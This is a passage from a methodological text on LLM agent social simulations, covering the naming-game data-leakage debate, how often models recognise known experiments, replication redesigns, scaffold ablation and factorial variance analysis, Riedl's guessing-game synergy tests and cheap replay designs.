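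The most detailed dispute about whether agents recognise the experiment concerns the naming game, in which paired agents try to choose the same word. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reports games played in populations of 24 copies of one model. A program repeatedly draws two agents at random, and each picks a word from a list. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't.

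The prompt shows an agent its last five interactions, including both players' choices and the points the agent earned. It describes a game of 100 rounds between Player 1 and Player 2, and does not mention that the partner changes or that there is a wider population. Agents therefore have a reason to match their partner, but no reason to seek agreement across the group.

In the simplest version, the only words are Q and M. Flint Ashery and colleagues measured how often Llama 3.1 70B chose each word after the most likely histories. The table uses their figures to follow four agents, with an assumed first round and the more probable choice in every later round.

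| Round | Pair | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | Both happen to pick M | Match |
| 1 | C and D | C happens to pick Q, D picks M | Mismatch |
| 2 | A and C | A repeats M (99.0%), C copies D's M (95.1%) | Match |
| 2 | B and D | B repeats M (99.0%), D copies C's Q (99.5%) | Mismatch |
| 3 | C and D | C repeats M (100%), D goes back to M (84.8%) | Match |
| 3 | A and B | A repeats M (99.9%), B tries Q (84.1%) | Mismatch |

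Three of the four agents now use M. An agent that tries Q will usually meet an agent using M and lose points, and M gradually fills the agents' memories. With ten words to choose from, populations of all four models tested settled on a single word, and three of the models did so within about 15 population rounds. Populations of 200 also reached consensus.

### The objection: the models already know the game

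Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that anything spontaneous happened. They point out that the simulation code contains a rule from the original naming game, which cuts an agent's vocabulary to the matched word after a success. If this rule limited the models' choices, agents would always repeat a successful word. The published probabilities show that they did so 99.4% of the time, which suggests that the rule did not limit them. But in their reply, the original authors defend the rule as a standard part of the game without explaining how it affects the models, so it is worth checking the code.

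Barrie and Törnberg's main objection is data leakage, meaning that the models' training data already contained the result. They gave the game's description to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled any theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. Most models identified a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted the convergence. GPT-4.1 gave all three answers and mentioned the formation of social conventions, but did not use the term "naming game".

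Agents would converge whether they worked out what to do from the payoffs or repeated what they had read about such games. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that the experiment cannot distinguish the two.

Their test shows that the knowledge was available to the models, but not that the agents used it. The questions were also leading. One asked for a theory from social science, and another presupposed that the game would converge. During the game itself, the agents had to give their choice before any reasoning, and the listed settings limited their output to six tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They therefore couldn't write out a theory first, although knowledge can influence a choice without appearing in the text.

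### The authors' reply

Flint Ashery and colleagues answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), starting with the changing population. When they asked eight models whether they were playing one opponent or a whole population, the models always answered one opponent. GPT-4.1 had predicted that players would "lock in" to their first successful choice. In a population, this would prevent consensus, because if A and B locked in to M while C and D locked in to Q, the two pairs could never agree. Since the populations did reach consensus, the agents must have adapted to the partners they met.

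In further runs, the researchers let a population settle on one word, then added stubborn agents that always used the other. Among 48 Llama 3 agents, a single stubborn agent could overturn a consensus on Q, while overturning M took six. Llama 2 populations of 24 needed 11 and 16 respectively. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q for M without any stubborn agents. Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that a model repeating a known outcome would have kept the established word.

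This rules out a fixed script, but the leakage objection doesn't depend on one. An agent could have learned from a textbook the general lesson of coordination games, which is to choose what your partner will probably choose. It would then repeat a word after a match, usually copy its partner after a mismatch, and eventually follow a persistent minority. The argument therefore shows that the agents responded to their history, but not where they learned to do so.

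Flint Ashery and colleagues also argue in their reply that a model can recognise a game and still take the prompt literally. They admit that this is difficult to test conclusively, but there is some evidence for it. In their original study, agents sometimes accepted a loss to harm their co-player, which makes no sense in a game where both always receive the same payoff. *Bias Cascade* (2026) gave models background on an experiment, historical material about classic studies, or the model's own statement of the expected effect. None of these significantly improved how well the simulations reproduced the effect, so knowing a result is evidently not enough to produce it.

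That makes a model's ability to name the game weaker evidence that it is following the textbook, but doesn't rule this out in a particular study. The same paper reports that in informal tests of the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division of money and the other may reject it, most models said they based their choices on the existing literature.

Their best argument concerns group bias, because an agent could not have learned from a textbook whether a population should settle on Q or M. With an empty memory, Llama 3 picked M 2,435 times out of 5,000, slightly less than half, yet all 40 of its populations settled on M. For Llama 3.1, the choice probabilities show how such a preference arises. After playing Q and then M and failing both times, an agent chose M 55% of the time. If it had treated the words alike, it would have chosen M 45% of the time after failing with M and then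 Q, but it chose M 85% of the time. This asymmetry makes M slightly more common, so agents then meet M more often.

The claim that group bias arises without individual bias needs some qualification, because the test for individual bias covers only the first choice, when an agent's memory is empty. A researcher could find the asymmetry without a population, by showing a single agent an invented history of two failures. The population amplifies this individual bias, which the first-choice test misses. The evidence is also stronger for some models and words than for others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's populations settled on M in 26 of 40 runs, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

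Even so, group bias is better evidence against leakage than consensus, because agents can reach consensus with only a sensible rule for interacting in pairs. A simulation with simple rule-based agents produced a similar curve. Consensus can still be emergent, as it was among Luc Steels's hand-coded agents, but leakage threatens the further claim that the models worked out for themselves how to form a convention.

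### Experiments that could separate the explanations

A completely new game or strict control over the training data would persuade Barrie and Törnberg. They doubt that disguising the words would help, since the structure remains recognisable.

An easier test would keep the prompt's description of a partnership game but reward the players for choosing different words. Agents that read the payoffs would learn to choose different words, while agents that followed the familiar pattern would keep trying to match. This would show whether recognition overrides the prompt, though not where the agents' skill came from.

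Testing whether the agents' skill comes from the literature requires a model that has not read it. *The PIMMUR Principles* suggests models trained only on historical text, such as Talkie-13B, a "vintage" model whose training text ends in 1930. If a population of such models formed conventions, they could not have learned to do so from modern game theory. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a small model might simply play badly.

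Researchers can also compare a textbook experiment with a version that has the same structure but invented content. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) does this for classic psychology experiments, including Asch's conformity experiment, in which scripted peers give a wrong answer before the subject responds. One effect appeared only with the textbook label, another appeared with or without it, and one never appeared. Researchers therefore can't assume that recognition inflates every result, or know in advance how much it inflates any of them. These experiments used single agents or scripted peers, so nobody can yet say whether the same holds for agents that influence one another freely.

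### How often models recognise a study

Most researchers don't know whether their agents could recognise the experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles*, discussed earlier, used six models from 2026 to test this in its audit of published simulations. Each model read a study's instructions and was asked to forget them, infer what the user wanted, say whether the design replicated a known social experiment, and name the phenomenon under study. Three models then judged whether the answer was right.

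The six models identified a study's purpose in 65.2% of cases on average, with individual models ranging from 60% to 72%. They recognised game-theoretic studies most often.

| Kind of study | Purpose identified |
|---|---|
| Strategic games and social dilemmas, overall | 84.2% |
| Ultimatum and dictator games | 95.2% |
| Public goods and shared resources | 91.2% |
| Coordination games | 63.3% |
| Opinions and the spread of information | 69.7% |
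| Negotiation, teamwork and other group processes | 56.9% |
| Markets, crowds, evacuations and other collective behaviour | 55.9% |
| Social cognition | 47.7% |

The fishery is in the group with a figure of 91.2%. The figure for coordination games, which include the naming game, is much lower, but it is based on at most eight studies.

An earlier pilot, with models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4, found a recognition rate of 50.8%. *The PIMMUR Principles* takes the higher rate in the later audit as a sign that the problem grows with capability. This is plausible, but the pilot covered only 39 papers and the audit covered 350, so a different mix of subjects may explain part of the increase. Giving the older models the same instructions as the newer ones would show whether recognition rises with capability.

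The test also tells the model that somebody is studying it and asks for the name of the phenomenon. It measures whether a model can recognise the study when asked, and models may do so more often than agents think of the study during a run. For some games, such as the ultimatum game, it is close to a reading test, because explaining the rules means describing the experiment.

Agents' reasoning during a run is more direct evidence that they use their recognition of the experiment. When *The PIMMUR Principles* repeated a study of friendship and enmity, agents often cited the theory being tested while deciding whom to like.

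### Friends, enemies and a theory the agents could name

That theory is Fritz Heider's account of social balance. Three people form a balanced group if all are friends, or if two friends share an enemy. A later extension also counts three mutual enemies as balanced. *Large Language Models Can Achieve Social Balance* (2024) had reported that agents move towards such patterns. Its prompt gave an agent three opinions: its own opinion of a second agent, the second agent's opinion of a third, and its own opinion of the third. The agent then had to say whether its new opinion of the second would be negative or positive.

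The repetition used Llama 3 70B. Three agents can like or dislike one another in 64 combinations, and the researchers started ten runs from each. They then ran a redesigned version in which the agents had names and personalities and wrote their opinions in their own words, which a sentiment program scored as positive or negative. Each agent also had to infer from a group conversation how the other two felt about each other, instead of reading it in the prompt.

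The share of balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4%, a difference of 26.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 21.0 to 31.6). In the redesigned version, an agent that had befriended two agents who were enemies of each other typically remarked on the tension and stayed friends with both.

*The PIMMUR Principles* goes too far in concluding that the emergent balance vanishes. If balance requires mutual feelings, as the definition suggests, only five of the 64 starting combinations are balanced, or about 8%. A final share of 34.4% would still be a considerable rise. Part of that rise may come from general friendliness, though, since three agents who all like one another count as balanced.

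An ablation tested each change separately. Free-text opinions alone had a negligible effect, so the sentiment program probably did not cause the decline. Personalities reduced the balanced share by 14 points. The change meant to keep agents unaware of the theory reduced it by 26 points, as much as the full redesign.

The paper infers that agents in the original version were recalling sociology textbooks. The agents' references to Heider support this, but the ablation does not test it separately. The "unawareness" change withheld what the other two agents thought of each other. An agent needs that information to balance its relationships, whether or not it has heard of Heider. Someone who doesn't know that two friends hate each other has no reason to choose between them. The 26 points therefore combine the effect of hiding the theory with the effect of withholding information the agent needs,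 and the experiment does not show how large each effect is.

### Following the herd

The same difficulty affects the repetition of *Herd Behavior* (2025), which studied whether agents abandon their answers to follow others. In the original design, an agent sees a multiple-choice question and is told what its peers chose. The peers do not exist, and the experimenter writes their answers into the prompt.

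The researchers repeated this with GPT-4o-mini on 2,152 questions, 198 of them difficult science questions and the rest about social situations. They determined the model's preferred answer from its probabilities, then had the supposed peers favour the second most probable answer, the least probable one or a random one. In the redesigned version, the researchers prompted real agents to favour the chosen answer. The tested agent talked with these agents over four turns and never received a count.

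Agents changed their answers after the conversation less often in the new design than in the original. The paper reports an odds ratio of 1.54, so if 40% had switched in the original design, about 30% would have switched in the new one. In some configurations the effect disappeared, but on average a good deal of switching could remain, so calling herding in general a methodological artefact is an overstatement. The statistical model described in the methods has no term for the difference between the designs, so it is unclear how the researchers arrived at the ratio.

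A list of eight identical answers shows at a glance that everyone disagrees with the agent. After a short conversation, the agent may have missed the majority, or may have heard poor arguments for the wrong answer. Either would reduce herding even in an agent that had never encountered a conformity experiment. The researchers could simply ask the agent afterwards how many peers supported each answer, and compare the two designs only for agents that had perceived the same majority.

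### A network that kept its shape

The third repetition has a different outcome. *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models* (2023) let agents join a network one at a time and choose whom to befriend. It tested for preferential attachment, in which the probability that a newcomer chooses member i is

P(i) = kᵢ / Σⱼ kⱼ

where kᵢ is the member's current number of friends. A member with 30 friends is then ten times as likely to gain the next one as a member with three. The result is a broad distribution, with a few highly connected members and many with few friends. In its upper range, the share of members with k friends is roughly proportional to k^(−α), a power law.

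The original prompt listed each member's name and number of friends, which comes close to stating the theory. In the redesigned version, a newcomer chats with every member for four turns, writes a one-sentence impression of each, and chooses friends based on these impressions, without ever seeing how many friends anyone has.

The distribution remained broad under the new design, with an estimated exponent α of 2.13, compared with 1.90 under the original. The difference is not significant (95% confidence interval −0.37 to 0.84), and tests could not reject a power law in either case. The networks are therefore compatible with the same shape, but with 300 agents and such a wide interval, a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

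The pattern can therefore appear without an explicit list of friend counts. But the redesigned network probably grows by another mechanism, since newcomers cannot prefer popular members if they don't know who is popular. Perhaps most newcomers like the same friendly personalities, and early arrivals have more chances to be chosen. The original study had already found a broad distribution when agents saw only names, because the model favoured some names over others. To claim preferential attachment, a researcher would have to show that members with more friends attract more newcomers than members with fewer friends but similar personalities and arrival times.

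### Hiding the label without hiding the facts

Conversation also takes a lot of computation. In the original network design, 300 newcomers make 300 decisions, but in the new one they also hold 44,850 conversations per run. The 2,500 agents of the original study would have needed more than three million conversations, so the researchers used a smaller network.

More seriously, conversation changes the task. In all three repetitions, agents lost information that the original prompt had supplied and had to recover it by talking. That may be more realistic, since people rarely receive a table of who dislikes whom, and realism alone can justify the design in a simulation of people. But because the task has changed, a different result doesn't show that the agents had been acting out a theory they recognised.

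To isolate recognition, a builder has to vary the label and the information independently. For social balance, this would take four versions:

| | Agents know how the other two feel | Agents don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook wording | "Individual 2 has a negative opinion of Individual 3" | The same format, with that line missing |
| Everyday wording | "Ben hasn't spoken to Carla since she sold his boat" | Ordinary facts about Ben and Carla, none about their quarrel |

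The difference between the rows would measure the effect of the wording, and the difference between the columns would measure the effect of the information. The builder would also have to run a recognition test on every version, using the same model that plays the agents. The PIMMUR researchers screened their redesigned prompts with GPT-4o, but a newer model might recognise a design that GPT-4o missed.

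The fishery can be disguised in a similar way. Ten laboratories could share a bacterial culture that doubles overnight up to a fixed limit, with the same numbers and payoffs as the lake. If agents show equal restraint in both versions, the fishing story is not responsible for it, though they may still recognise the underlying commons problem, as Barrie and Törnberg would expect. If the results differ, the cause could be the loss of the fishing label or a new association with laboratories, such as an expectation that scientists share. Testing several unrelated disguises would help to separate these two causes, since all of them would remove the fishing story but they would be unlikely to share new associations.

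## Testing whether a result comes from the agents or the scaffold

If the agents preserve the lake under several unrelated disguises, the fishing story probably does not explain their restraint. A line of advice, the message channel, the order of turns or the choice of model still could. A researcher can narrow these down by building the scaffold in small steps and then testing what the result depends on:

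1. Define what counts as observable interaction and the share of runs that must show it.
2. Start with the rules and a working interface, and add one part at a time until enough runs show interaction.
3. Freeze the scaffold and measure the outcome in new runs.
4. Remove parts, alone and in combination.
5. Paraphrase the prompt.
6. Reverse any instruction that may be steering the agents.
7. Run the same scaffold with other models.
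8. Replace the agents with scripted or random ones.

### Building up without selecting for the result

The researcher should define interaction without reference to the outcome. In the fishery, a run could count as interactive if every agent submits a readable catch in each of the first three months and at least seven of the ten answer another agent's message. If the definition also required an agreed quota, it would favour scaffolds that produce quotas, and the researcher would be selecting for the result. If the agents have no message channel, the researcher can test for interaction by saving the game, changing the other agents' recorded catches and checking whether an agent then chooses differently.

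Suppose the researcher wants at least 16 of 20 runs to meet the definition. In this invented example, only 2 runs meet it with the rules alone. Adding a record of past catches raises the number to 6, a message channel raises it to 13, and a round of talk before each catch raises it to 18. The researcher stops there, even if advice about quotas would make the conversations livelier. Twenty runs give only a rough estimate, since 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true share between about 70% and 97%.

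The outcome has to be measured in new runs, because a scaffold may have passed the pilot partly by luck. The analysis should include runs that stall. If silent groups tend to empty the lake, leaving them out makes the agents look more careful than they are.

### What each test can establish

| Test | If the result changes | If the result stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a part | The result depends on that part in this scaffold | The part is not necessary here, but another part may do the same job |
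| Paraphrase the prompt | Incidental wording contributes | The result holds for these wordings, which may all contain the same hint |
| Reverse an instruction | The instruction influences the agents | Something else outweighs the instruction |
| Swap the model | The model contributes | The cause may be the scaffold, the environment or training that the models share |
| Use scripted or random agents | The language models add something to this baseline | The result does not require a language model |

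A non-significant difference isn't enough to conclude that a result stayed the same, because small experiments often miss real differences. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, recommend an equivalence test for comparisons with simple agents. The researcher decides in advance how large a difference would matter, such as one month of survival, and claims equivalence only if the data rule out a larger difference in either direction.

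Removing one part at a time can miss parts that substitute for each other. Suppose a simulated lake survives 12 months if the agents have either advice or a reflection step, and four months if they have neither. Removing either one from the full scaffold changes nothing, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that neither matters. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) avoids this by testing all 32 combinations of five scaffold components.

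Paraphrasing a prompt can change results a great deal or hardly at all. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) compares "Now make your decision" with "Please make your decision now" and finds no credible effect on cooperation. But in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026), changing how the prompt presented a repeated game raised cooperation from 0 to 37 out of 40. That change affected both the wording and its position, so the experiment does not show which mattered.

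Layout can also affect results. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) described the same strategic player in prose, in a bullet list and in a table. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) reports that the change of format shifted the cooperation rate by 76 percentage points in one comparison, but by only about one point with DeepSeek-V3.

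Downes and colleagues tested seven changes in a new version of the naming game, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The original prompt casts the model as an outside observer who predicts what Player 1 will do. With their closest reconstruction, populations settled on M in 7 of 20 runs. Six of the changes were ones that a reader of the original paper might reasonably have made, such as showing the memory as a story. With each of these, populations settled on M in 6 to 11 of 20 runs. The seventh change was to address the model as the player, and all 20 populations then settled on M, about three times as fast.

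Testing single agents would not have predicted this result. With an empty memory, an agent chose M 68% of the time as an observer and 59% as a player, so M looked slightly weaker in the player version, where it always won. Tests of single agents therefore cannot replace runs with the whole group. Downes and colleagues used a different model and different sampling settings, so the experiment doesn't refute their original study.

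Reversing the agents' instructions works best as a test with three versions, as in the fake-news study: the original instruction, no instruction and the opposite instruction. Researchers can also reverse the incentives. Taillandier and colleagues suggest changing conditions such as prices and checking whether the agents respond in the direction that the theory predicts. In the fishery, researchers could change the prompt so that the fish no longer breed. If the agents conserve the stock exactly as before, they may be following a habit rather than responding to the rules.

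**Scripted and random agents.** Random agents show what the environment produces without any reasoning. A competent scripted or trained policy, like the trained agents in ALEM, shows how much better other agents can do than the language models. Researchers can also mix different kinds of agents. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) includes populations in which a fifth of the agents act randomly.

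Taillandier and colleagues propose a more demanding comparison. The researcher records how often the language-model agents choose each action, then runs agents that choose at random with the same frequencies and never interact. They argue that if the lake lasts equally long with the random agents, the language-model agents' deliberation has no identifiable effect on the outcome.

This comparison can hide the effect of conversation. Suppose every agent catches five tonnes instead of ten because of the conversation. The random agents, which copy the frequencies observed after the conversation, will also catch about five tonnes and preserve the lake. The researcher would conclude that conversation made no difference, although it had determined the catches. Taking the frequencies from agents that played without messages would avoid this mistake.

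### Counting runs instead of agents

Ten agents in one lake do not provide ten independent observations, because they respond to the same stock and read the same messages. If each run has m agents and the outcomes of two agents in the same run have a correlation of ρ, then n agents are worth about

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 20 runs of ten agents and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 agents are worth about 36. For an outcome that belongs to the whole group, such as months survived, there are only 20 observations.

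Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, also treat the run as the unit of analysis. They gave eight copies of a Qwen3 model private briefs about dividing a public budget. In some runs, the copies then talked in pairs for 30 rounds. All copies answered a short personality questionnaire before and after. In both budget scenarios, the answers shifted about 0.18 points more per trait when the copies had talked than when they had only received the briefs.

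Another control weakens the case that conversation caused this extra shift. Agents that used the same number of model calls to write alone showed about three quarters of it, and the remaining difference from the agents that talked was not significant. The study therefore gives better evidence that long runs change agents than that conversation does. A shift in the average also doesn't show that agents in the same run are correlated, and so not independent. Researchers should still count runs rather than agents as independent observations, because interacting agents share a history. The solitary-writing control would also be useful in any study that attributes a change to conversation.

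### A fishery with two models and two scaffolds

Testing models and scaffolds separately can miss cases where a scaffold affects some models differently from others. A factorial experiment can detect these differences because it runs every model under every scaffold.

| Outcome | Model | "Plain" scaffold | "Advice" scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months survived | A | 4 | 11 |
| Months survived | B | 3 | 12 |
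| Messages proposing quotas | A | 60% | 64% |
| Messages proposing quotas | B | 20% | 28% |

The analysis divides each result into four parts,

y = μ + α + β + γ

where μ is the overall mean, α the effect of the model, β the effect of the scaffold and γ their interaction, which is whatever remains in that cell.

For months survived, the overall mean is 7.5. Both models also average 7.5, so α is zero. The plain scaffold averages 3.5 months and the advice scaffold 11.5, so β is −4 or +4. These effects predict 3.5 months for model A with the plain scaffold. The result is 4, so γ is 0.5, and it has the same size in the other cells. Squaring each effect and adding it up over the four cells gives the sums of squares:

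- scaffold: 4 × 4² = 64
- model: 0
- interaction: 4 × 0.5² = 1

The scaffold thus accounts for 64/65, or 98%, of the variation between cells.

For quota proposals, the overall mean is 43%. The models average 62% and 24%, each 19 points from the mean, while the scaffolds average 40% and 46%. The sums of squares are 1,444 for the model, 36 for the scaffold and 4 for the interaction, so the model accounts for 97% of the variation.

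In the same runs, how long the lake lasts depends almost entirely on the scaffold, while how often the agents propose quotas depends almost entirely on the model. Model A may propose many quotas that are too high until the advice corrects them. Reporting only survival might therefore suggest that the choice of model hardly matters for cooperation, and reporting only messages might suggest that the scaffold hardly matters.

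One run per cell is not enough to distinguish the interaction from noise. Suppose each survival figure is the mean of five runs, and runs within a cell have a standard deviation of three months. The sums of squares over all 20 runs are then 320 for the scaffold, 5 for the interaction and 144 for differences between repeated runs. The scaffold's share of the total falls to 68%. Its effect is still clearly larger than chance would produce, but the interaction is not.

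The shares also depend on which scaffolds the researcher compares. Suppose the alternative to the plain scaffold is a light rewording of it, and that under the rewording model A's lake survives five months and model B's four. The sums of squares for survival are then 1 for the scaffold and 1 for the model, so the scaffold's share falls from 98% to 50% even though the models are the same.

Definitions of the scaffold's share can also differ. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which divides scores on medical tasks in a similar way, defines the harness share as the harness effect plus the interaction. By that definition, the scaffold would account for all the variation between cells in the first survival example. Reporting the interaction separately, as the paper also does, avoids the ambiguity.

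### Why published shares disagree

Published estimates of how much the scaffold matters vary greatly. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), three models attempted 642 programming tasks under three scaffolds. The task explained 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. But Zhang and colleagues cite another coding benchmark on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks with one scaffold and 34% with another. Most published estimates come from tests of single agents, so they may not apply to groups.

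A scaffold can explain a small share of the variance and still have an important effect. If agents solve 45% of tasks under one scaffold and 55% under another, many people would consider the difference important. Yet the scaffold explains only 1% of the variance in individual successes and failures, because most of that variance is between attempts under the same scaffold. A share calculated from cell averages, as in the fishery, leaves that variation out and will usually be much larger. Researchers should therefore report the differences in the original units along with the shares.

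Averaging over several tests can also hide a scaffold's effect. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analyses 60,112 safety outcomes and attributes about 0.5% of the variance to the scaffold and 1.5% to the interaction between scaffold and benchmark. A scaffold may improve a model's results on one safety test and worsen them on another, much as the advice in the fishery affected survival and messages very differently.

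### Why a common scaffold is not automatically fair

Giving every model the same scaffold may favour the models that the scaffold happens to suit. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues examined 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which often runs a model under both a general-purpose scaffold and one designed for a particular benchmark. On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, switching from the general scaffold to a research scaffold raised some models' scores and lowered others. On ScienceAgentBench, models consistently did better with a scaffold that let them debug their own work. On most benchmarks, the ranking of models changed considerably with the scaffold.

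Gundlach and colleagues call their work a first pass. Most comparisons use the same general scaffold as the baseline, the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks, and we can't tell from the data which components caused the differences. Their finding that scaffolds explain more variation than models do is about performance for a given price, so it is consistent with scaffolds having a small effect on accuracy alone.

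Some evidence suggests that interactions between model and scaffold are usually modest. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) attributes only around 1% of the total variance to them. But even a small interaction can reverse the order of two models with similar scores. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a scaffold with worked examples was among the best of four for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but the second worst for Claude Haiku 4.5. Each score came from only 15 tasks attempted once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

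The right comparison depends on the claim. To measure how models perform in deployment, Gundlach and colleagues recommend fixing the scaffold that people will actually use. They recommend taking each model's best result from several scaffolds if the goal is to find the most the models can do. In that case, every model should get the same number of attempts to find a good scaffold, because otherwise the results will favor the developers who keep trying longest.

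Neither solution fits a propensity study. No scaffold is best for measuring restraint, and choosing the one that produces the most restraint would predetermine the result. The researcher can instead run every model under several neutral scaffolds and report all the results. If model A shows more restraint than model B under every scaffold, the claim that A is more restrained is reasonably secure. If the order changes between scaffolds, the conclusion is that neither model is more restrained in general.

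### Riedl's test for structure in a group

These comparisons require an outcome that the researcher can specify, such as months survived. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) uses a guessing game to address the more general question of whether a group has any structure beyond the separate behaviour of its members.

Ten agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't send messages, see one another's guesses or learn how many players there are. After each round, they hear only that the total was too high or too low.

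Agents that all reason alike tend to get stuck. Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 134. If they all guess 13, the total is 130, which is too low, and if they all guess 14, it is 140, which is too high. They can alternate between these numbers forever. To succeed, they have to guess different numbers, for example with six guessing 13 and four guessing 14.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts:

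- The plain prompt explains the game and advises a binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the remaining range.
- The persona prompt adds a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music.
- The theory-of-mind prompt keeps the persona and tells the agent to consider whether others are guessing higher or lower, and to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group".

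The analysis subtracts an equal share of the target from every guess. The result, Xₖ(t), is how far agent k was above or below its share in round t. Added together, these deviations give the group's error, V(t). The tests use mutual information, written I(X; Y), which measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. One of them calculates

S = I(V(t); V(t+1)) − Σₖ I(Xₖ(t); V(t+1))

A positive S means the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' individual guesses do with their separate contributions added together.

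Another test checks for synergy between pairs of agents, which is information that two agents' guesses provide together but neither provides alone. For example, suppose a lamp is on when its two switches are in different positions and off otherwise. Knowing the position of one switch doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on without also knowing the position of the other. A further test measures how well the guesses of three agents predict the group's next error.

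Short series of guesses can produce such patterns by chance, so Riedl compares the real data with shuffled versions. One shuffle swaps guesses among agents within a round, which keeps the total but destroys stable roles. Another rearranges blocks of rounds to disrupt the order of events. According to the appendix, these blocks move together for all agents, so guesses from the same round stay aligned. This second shuffle shows whether the order of rounds matters, but it can't show by itself that agents adapted to one another. Riedl therefore also uses a baseline of simple programs that run a binary search and ignore the other players.

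| Test | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents predict the next group error | P = 0.97 | P = 0.85 | P < 0.001 |
| Pair synergy, finer categories, time trend removed | P < 0.001 | P < 0.001 | P = 0.99 |
| Pair synergy, finer categories, compared with simple programs | P = 0.999 | P = 0.90 | P = 0.025 |

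Three agents' guesses predicted the group's next error only in the theory-of-mind groups, and stable differences between agents were also most common with that prompt. The evidence on pair synergy is less settled because, with finer categories for the guesses, the result for every prompt depends on the version of the test. The plain and persona groups pass one version and fail the other, while the theory-of-mind groups do the reverse. Riedl considers the comparison with simple programs stricter, which is reasonable because it removes patterns that a binary search produces by itself.

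The evidence from S is weaker still. Only about 3.5% of the groups were individually significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, although combining all the P values gave a highly significant result. For Llama 3.1 8B, 3.3% of the groups were significant but the combined P value was 1, so the combined result may depend on a few extreme groups. After correction for bias, the average S was slightly above zero with all three prompts, which suggests at most a weak tendency across many groups.

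More structure did not clearly improve performance, as success rates with GPT-4.1 did not differ significantly across the three prompts. Riedl estimated that the theory-of-mind prompt helped indirectly by increasing synergy, but the evidence was marginal (P = 0.053).

### When the prompt produces the structure

Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so there is good evidence that they caused the differences between conditions. The paper presents prompting as a way to steer loose collections of agents towards coordination. But the theory-of-mind prompt tells agents to look for roles and complement one another, and Riedl then finds complementary roles.

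The instruction accounts for only part of the result, because it doesn't specify who should guess high and who should guess low, and the agents can't discuss it. If the structure is real, they had to develop their differences from personas and feedback. The experiment therefore supports the claim that these agents can coordinate with little information when told to try, but not that they would organise themselves without being told.

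The plain prompt is not a neutral baseline either, because it advises every agent to search in the same way, which encourages the identical guesses that trap the group. Some of the apparent benefit of the other prompts may come from counteracting this advice. Riedl used a shorter prompt without the advice in preliminary experiments, and adding it to the main comparison would help. Adding a theory-of-mind prompt without personas would also help, since the present design always combines theory of mind with personas.

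A fix for Qwen3 agents shows how a scaffold can easily create structure. The agents kept reconsidering their guesses without reaching an answer, so Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they had re-evaluated it more than once. This stopped the repeated reconsidering, but agents that each repeat a different guess will also appear to have stable roles. Between 89% and 97% of the Qwen3 groups showed significant differences between agents, depending on the prompt. Running another model with and without the added instruction would show how much it contributes to these differences.

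An information measure can detect that a group has structure, but researchers have to experiment with the prompt to find where the structure comes from. In the fishery, such a measure might show that some agents reliably reduce their catch when others increase theirs. If this pattern disappears when researchers remove "balance one another's catches" from the prompt, the agents were following that instruction.

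### Replaying one decision to save money

Testing every combination of five removable parts is expensive, because it requires 32 scaffolds, and 20 runs of each make 640 games for a single model. For some Diplomacy experiments, such as their tests of the order prompt, Duffy and colleagues instead replayed a single saved phase under changed conditions, a method they call Critical State Analysis. They replay each phase between 30 and 120 times, which uses about 1/80 of the tokens needed to play the same number of full games up to the game year 1930. An experiment with 120 replays can cost less than $10.

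Replays work well for testing whether a line in the prompt changes the next decision. A researcher could save the fishery game in month five, with 40 tonnes left, and compare catches with and without the advice. But replaying one decision would not show whether agents keep their promises in month six, punish those who cheat or preserve the lake's fish stock. The saved game also contains messages and memories that agents wrote under the original prompt. If the advice shaped them, removing it in month five leaves much of its influence in place, so the replay may underestimate its effect.

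Repeating one moment many times says little about other moments. If decisions vary between saved states with variance σ² and between replays of the same state with variance τ², the average over K states with R replays each has a variance of

σ²/K + τ²/(K × R)

Suppose the variance between states and the variance between replays of the same state are both 1. The variance of the average is then about 1.01 with 120 replays of one state, but about 0.11 with 12 replays of each of ten states. The ten states should come from different games, which takes more tokens, but ten full games and 120 replays still use only about a tenth of the tokens of 120 full games. Researchers can use replays to choose which changes to test fully, then run complete games for any claim about the group's final outcome.

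### What a paper must publish

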